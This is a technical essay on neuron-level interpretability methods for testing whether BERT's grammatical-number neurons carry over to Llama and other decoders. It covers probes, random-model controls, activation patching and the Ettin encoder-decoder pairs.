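Normalization affects how much a neuron's output matters. Unlike BERT, Llama doesn't rescale the running sum between sublayers. If the sum grows from length 4 to length 40, an output vector of length 2 is a large change early and a small one later. Researchers can divide the output's length by the sum's length or, better, measure the output's effect on the prediction directly.

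Normalization can also give a neuron an effect that is hard to see in its output vector. In the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found a neuron with a very long output vector that hardly favors any token. The neuron lengthens the residual stream vector, so the final normalization shrinks what other components contributed. This makes the model less certain without changing which token it prefers. For example, if the scores of two candidate tokens fall from 3 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, the probability of the first falls from 88% to 73%.

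Llama predicts a word using only the words before it, so a fair test places all the evidence before the word that both models have to predict. The measurement also has to move from the masked position, where BERT predicts the word, to the token before it, where Llama does.

Llama-3.1-8B has about 12 times as many neurons as BERT-base, so each neuron may matter less. Universal neurons in GPT-2 often had near-duplicates in the same model, which could take over if a researcher removed only one. One control is to ablate the same share of neurons in both models, such as one in BERT and 12 in Llama. Another is to repeat the test on several sizes of the same model.

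### Testing BERT's number neurons in Llama

BERT's neurons for singular and plural determiners are a good test case because their function is simple. The original prompts don't work in Llama because it would have to predict the determiner without access to the noun that follows, so Niu and colleagues made the noun the target when they tested decoders. After "Craig explored that grocery", for example, the model should prefer "store" to "stores".

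Choosing a noun to fit a determiner is a different task from choosing a determiner to fit a noun, and the two seem to involve different neurons even within BERT. When the noun was the target, the search in BERT returned dozens of neurons, but neither of the two determiner neurons. If the search finds no determiner neuron in Llama with these prompts, the change of task is enough to explain the result.

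A better prompt keeps the determiner as the target and mentions the noun earlier, as in "Which horses did Carl cure? He cured". The next word could be "those" but not "that". The matching singular prompt has "horse" instead of "horses". The model's preference is

m = log P("these" or "those") − log P("this" or "that")

so m should be higher for the plural prompt. BERT should get the same text first, with a mask in place of the determiner. If its plural neuron has no effect on these prompts, they can't test whether the neuron's function carries over.

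In Llama, the researchers should record activations at "cured", where the model predicts the determiner, rather than at "those", where the model has already read the determiner and a probe could simply recognize it. Recording at "horses" is also possible, but neurons there may have a different function. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found separate SAE features in Pythia-70M for a plural noun, a plural subject and an upcoming plural verb.

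The next step is to fit sparse probes with one neuron, two neurons and so on, treating positive and negative activations separately. The training and test sets should contain different nouns, and the test set should include irregular plurals such as "mice". Then a probe can't succeed by memorizing nouns or detecting a final "s".

Assigning each noun a random control label provides a second check on memorization. The same nouns must appear in training and testing, because nothing can predict a random label for a new noun.

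### Comparison with an untrained model

Control labels can't show whether training produced the feature. For that, researchers can run the same analysis on models with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to human emotions, turns this into a statistical test. If B random versions of the model go through the same analysis,

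p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

The lowest possible p-value is 0.0099 with 100 random versions and 0.048 with 20. For a model as large as Llama, using 20 would take much less compute and be just enough to meet the usual 5% threshold.

The control makes a big difference in BERT. Probes for whether a movie review was positive did much better than guessing in every layer, but not significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than the control only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings, and some of it survives a pass through random layers.

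The same could happen with grammatical number in Llama. The embedding of "horses" may already mark it as plural, and random attention would mix some of that embedding into the vector at "cured". If a probe scores 95% on the trained model and 70% on untrained ones, training accounts for only 25 of the 45 points above chance.

The choice of random model matters too. Randomizing the whole model tests whether training mattered at all, while randomizing only the layers and keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the trained layers add anything. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The early trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the last layers did clearly better.

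Automatic descriptions should also be compared with those from a random model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders can get high interpretability scores even on random models.

### Changing the neurons and reading their outputs

To test whether Llama uses the information the probe finds, researchers should ablate the neurons, but ablation can miss neurons that have the same effect. Suppose neurons A and B are both active on plural prompts, and either one is enough to make the model choose "those". Removing only one of them changes nothing, but switching either one on in a singular prompt makes the model choose "those". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a circuit of this form to prove that faithfulness, the standard test for circuits, can't determine whether the right explanation is A, B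 or both, but setting single neurons to chosen values can.

The researchers should therefore also copy the neurons' activations from each plural prompt into the matching singular one, and the other way around. The effect is

(m after copying − m before) / (m on the other prompt − m before)

If m is −2 on the singular prompt, 2 on the plural prompt and −1 after copying, the effect is 1/4. For comparison, researchers should repeat the copying with random neurons from the same layers and with neurons that have a similar overall influence on predictions. Comparing only with random neurons is too weak a test, which was a problem with the ablations by Saki Norouzi and colleagues.

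We can also test the output vectors. Like BERT's plural neuron, a Llama neuron with the same function should promote plural words that we didn't use in the search, such as "two" and "several", once we account for the sign of its activation. It might also suppress singular words. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 that promote one group of tokens and suppress another.

Last, the researchers should repeat the whole test on other models. The five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds are a good place to start, because they can show how much the result varies by chance. The BERT result comes from a single trained model. If BERT models trained from other seeds lacked such a neuron, its absence from Llama would be very weak evidence of a difference between encoders and decoders. After GPT-2, the test should include Llama models of other sizes and a different family,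 such as Qwen.

### What would count as transfer

The researchers should decide in advance how large an effect they require in Llama. The fairest standard is the effect of suppressing BERT's neuron on the same prompts. In the original experiments, suppressing that neuron reversed only a few of BERT's choices, so BERT would also fail a test that required most of them to change.

| Result | Conclusion |
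|---|---|
| About a dozen neurons or fewer predict number for new nouns, have at least as large an effect as BERT's neuron, and promote plural words that the search didn't use | The function carried over |
| The same result also appears in other decoders | It is probably common in decoders, not specific to Llama |
| The probe does no better than on untrained models | No evidence of transfer |
| The probe beats the untrained models, but copying the activations has no more effect than in the comparison neurons | These neurons carry the information, but the function did not carry over to them |
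| Only thousands of neurons together have the effect | Llama has the ability, but not in a few neurons as in BERT |
| BERT's own neuron has no effect on the new prompts | The test is not valid |

In BERT, the plural neuron had a stronger effect than the singular one. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar asymmetry for verbs in Pythia-70M. When they removed plural features at a plural subject, the model switched to singular verbs, while removing the corresponding singular features had less effect. Results were similar in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, so one might expect Llama's plural neurons to have the larger effect too. If they did, that pattern would have carried over, which could be informative even if no single neuron matched BERT's. Niu and colleagues suspect that plurals are easier for a model to identify because the tokenizer often separates the plural ending from the word.

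### Paired encoders and decoders

Even if a BERT finding clearly failed to hold in Llama, that wouldn't show which difference between the models was responsible. ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, can help because, like Llama, it has a gated MLP and normalizes before each sublayer. If ModernBERT has a neuron for plural determiners, gating and the placement of normalization can't be the reason Llama lacks one.

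Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, went further and trained matched encoders and decoders, called Ettin. They followed ModernBERT's recipe with public data, training models of 17 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens. The two models in a pair have the same shape and training data, and differ only in whether attention can reach later tokens and whether they learn to predict masked words or the next token.

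Researchers could use Ettin to get from BERT to Llama in three steps:

1. From BERT to an Ettin encoder, the gate, the normalization and the training data change, but the direction of attention and the basic objective stay the same.
2. From the encoder to its paired decoder, only attention and the objective change.
3. From the decoder to Llama, the main changes are size and training data.

If the plural neuron disappears in the first step, the switch to next-token prediction can't be the reason. The pair with 150 million parameters is a sensible place to start. Its vectors have 768 dimensions, as in BERT-base, and its 22 layers have 1,152 neurons each, 25,344 in total.

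Within each pair, the training objective and the direction of attention change together while the rest of the architecture stays the same, so comparing the two models can't separate the effects of those two changes. The encoder also trains on fewer predictions for the same text, because it predicts only the masked tokens, which are 30% of the text for most of training, while the decoder makes a prediction at every position.

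A bigger problem is that the suite has only one encoder and one decoder of each size. Very few neurons match even between GPT-2 models that differ only in their seed, so a mismatch within an Ettin pair wouldn't show that the objective caused it. Researchers would need several seeds for each objective to check whether two encoders match each other better than an encoder matches a decoder. With the existing models, they can more safely compare general patterns, such as whether number neurons are in late layers.

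Weller and colleagues also continued training finished decoders as encoders for 50 billion tokens, and did the reverse with encoders. Each neuron keeps its number, so researchers can follow it from one objective to the other. The adapted decoder still predicts a masked token from the position before it, so researchers can measure the neuron at the same place relative to the predicted token before and after. However, 50 billion tokens is only about 2.5% of the original training, so a neuron might keep its function simply because the second phase was short. The adapted models also did not catch up with those trained on the objective from the start. For example, an ordinary encoder with 400 million parameters was better at judging whether one sentence follows from another than an adapted decoder with 1 billion.

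No neuron-level study of Ettin or ModernBERT appears to have come out by December 2026. Weller and colleagues compared the Ettin models on standard tasks and gender bias. They also released the training data and 236 checkpoints per model, so other researchers could test when in training a number neuron appears in an encoder and whether one appears at a similar point in its paired decoder.
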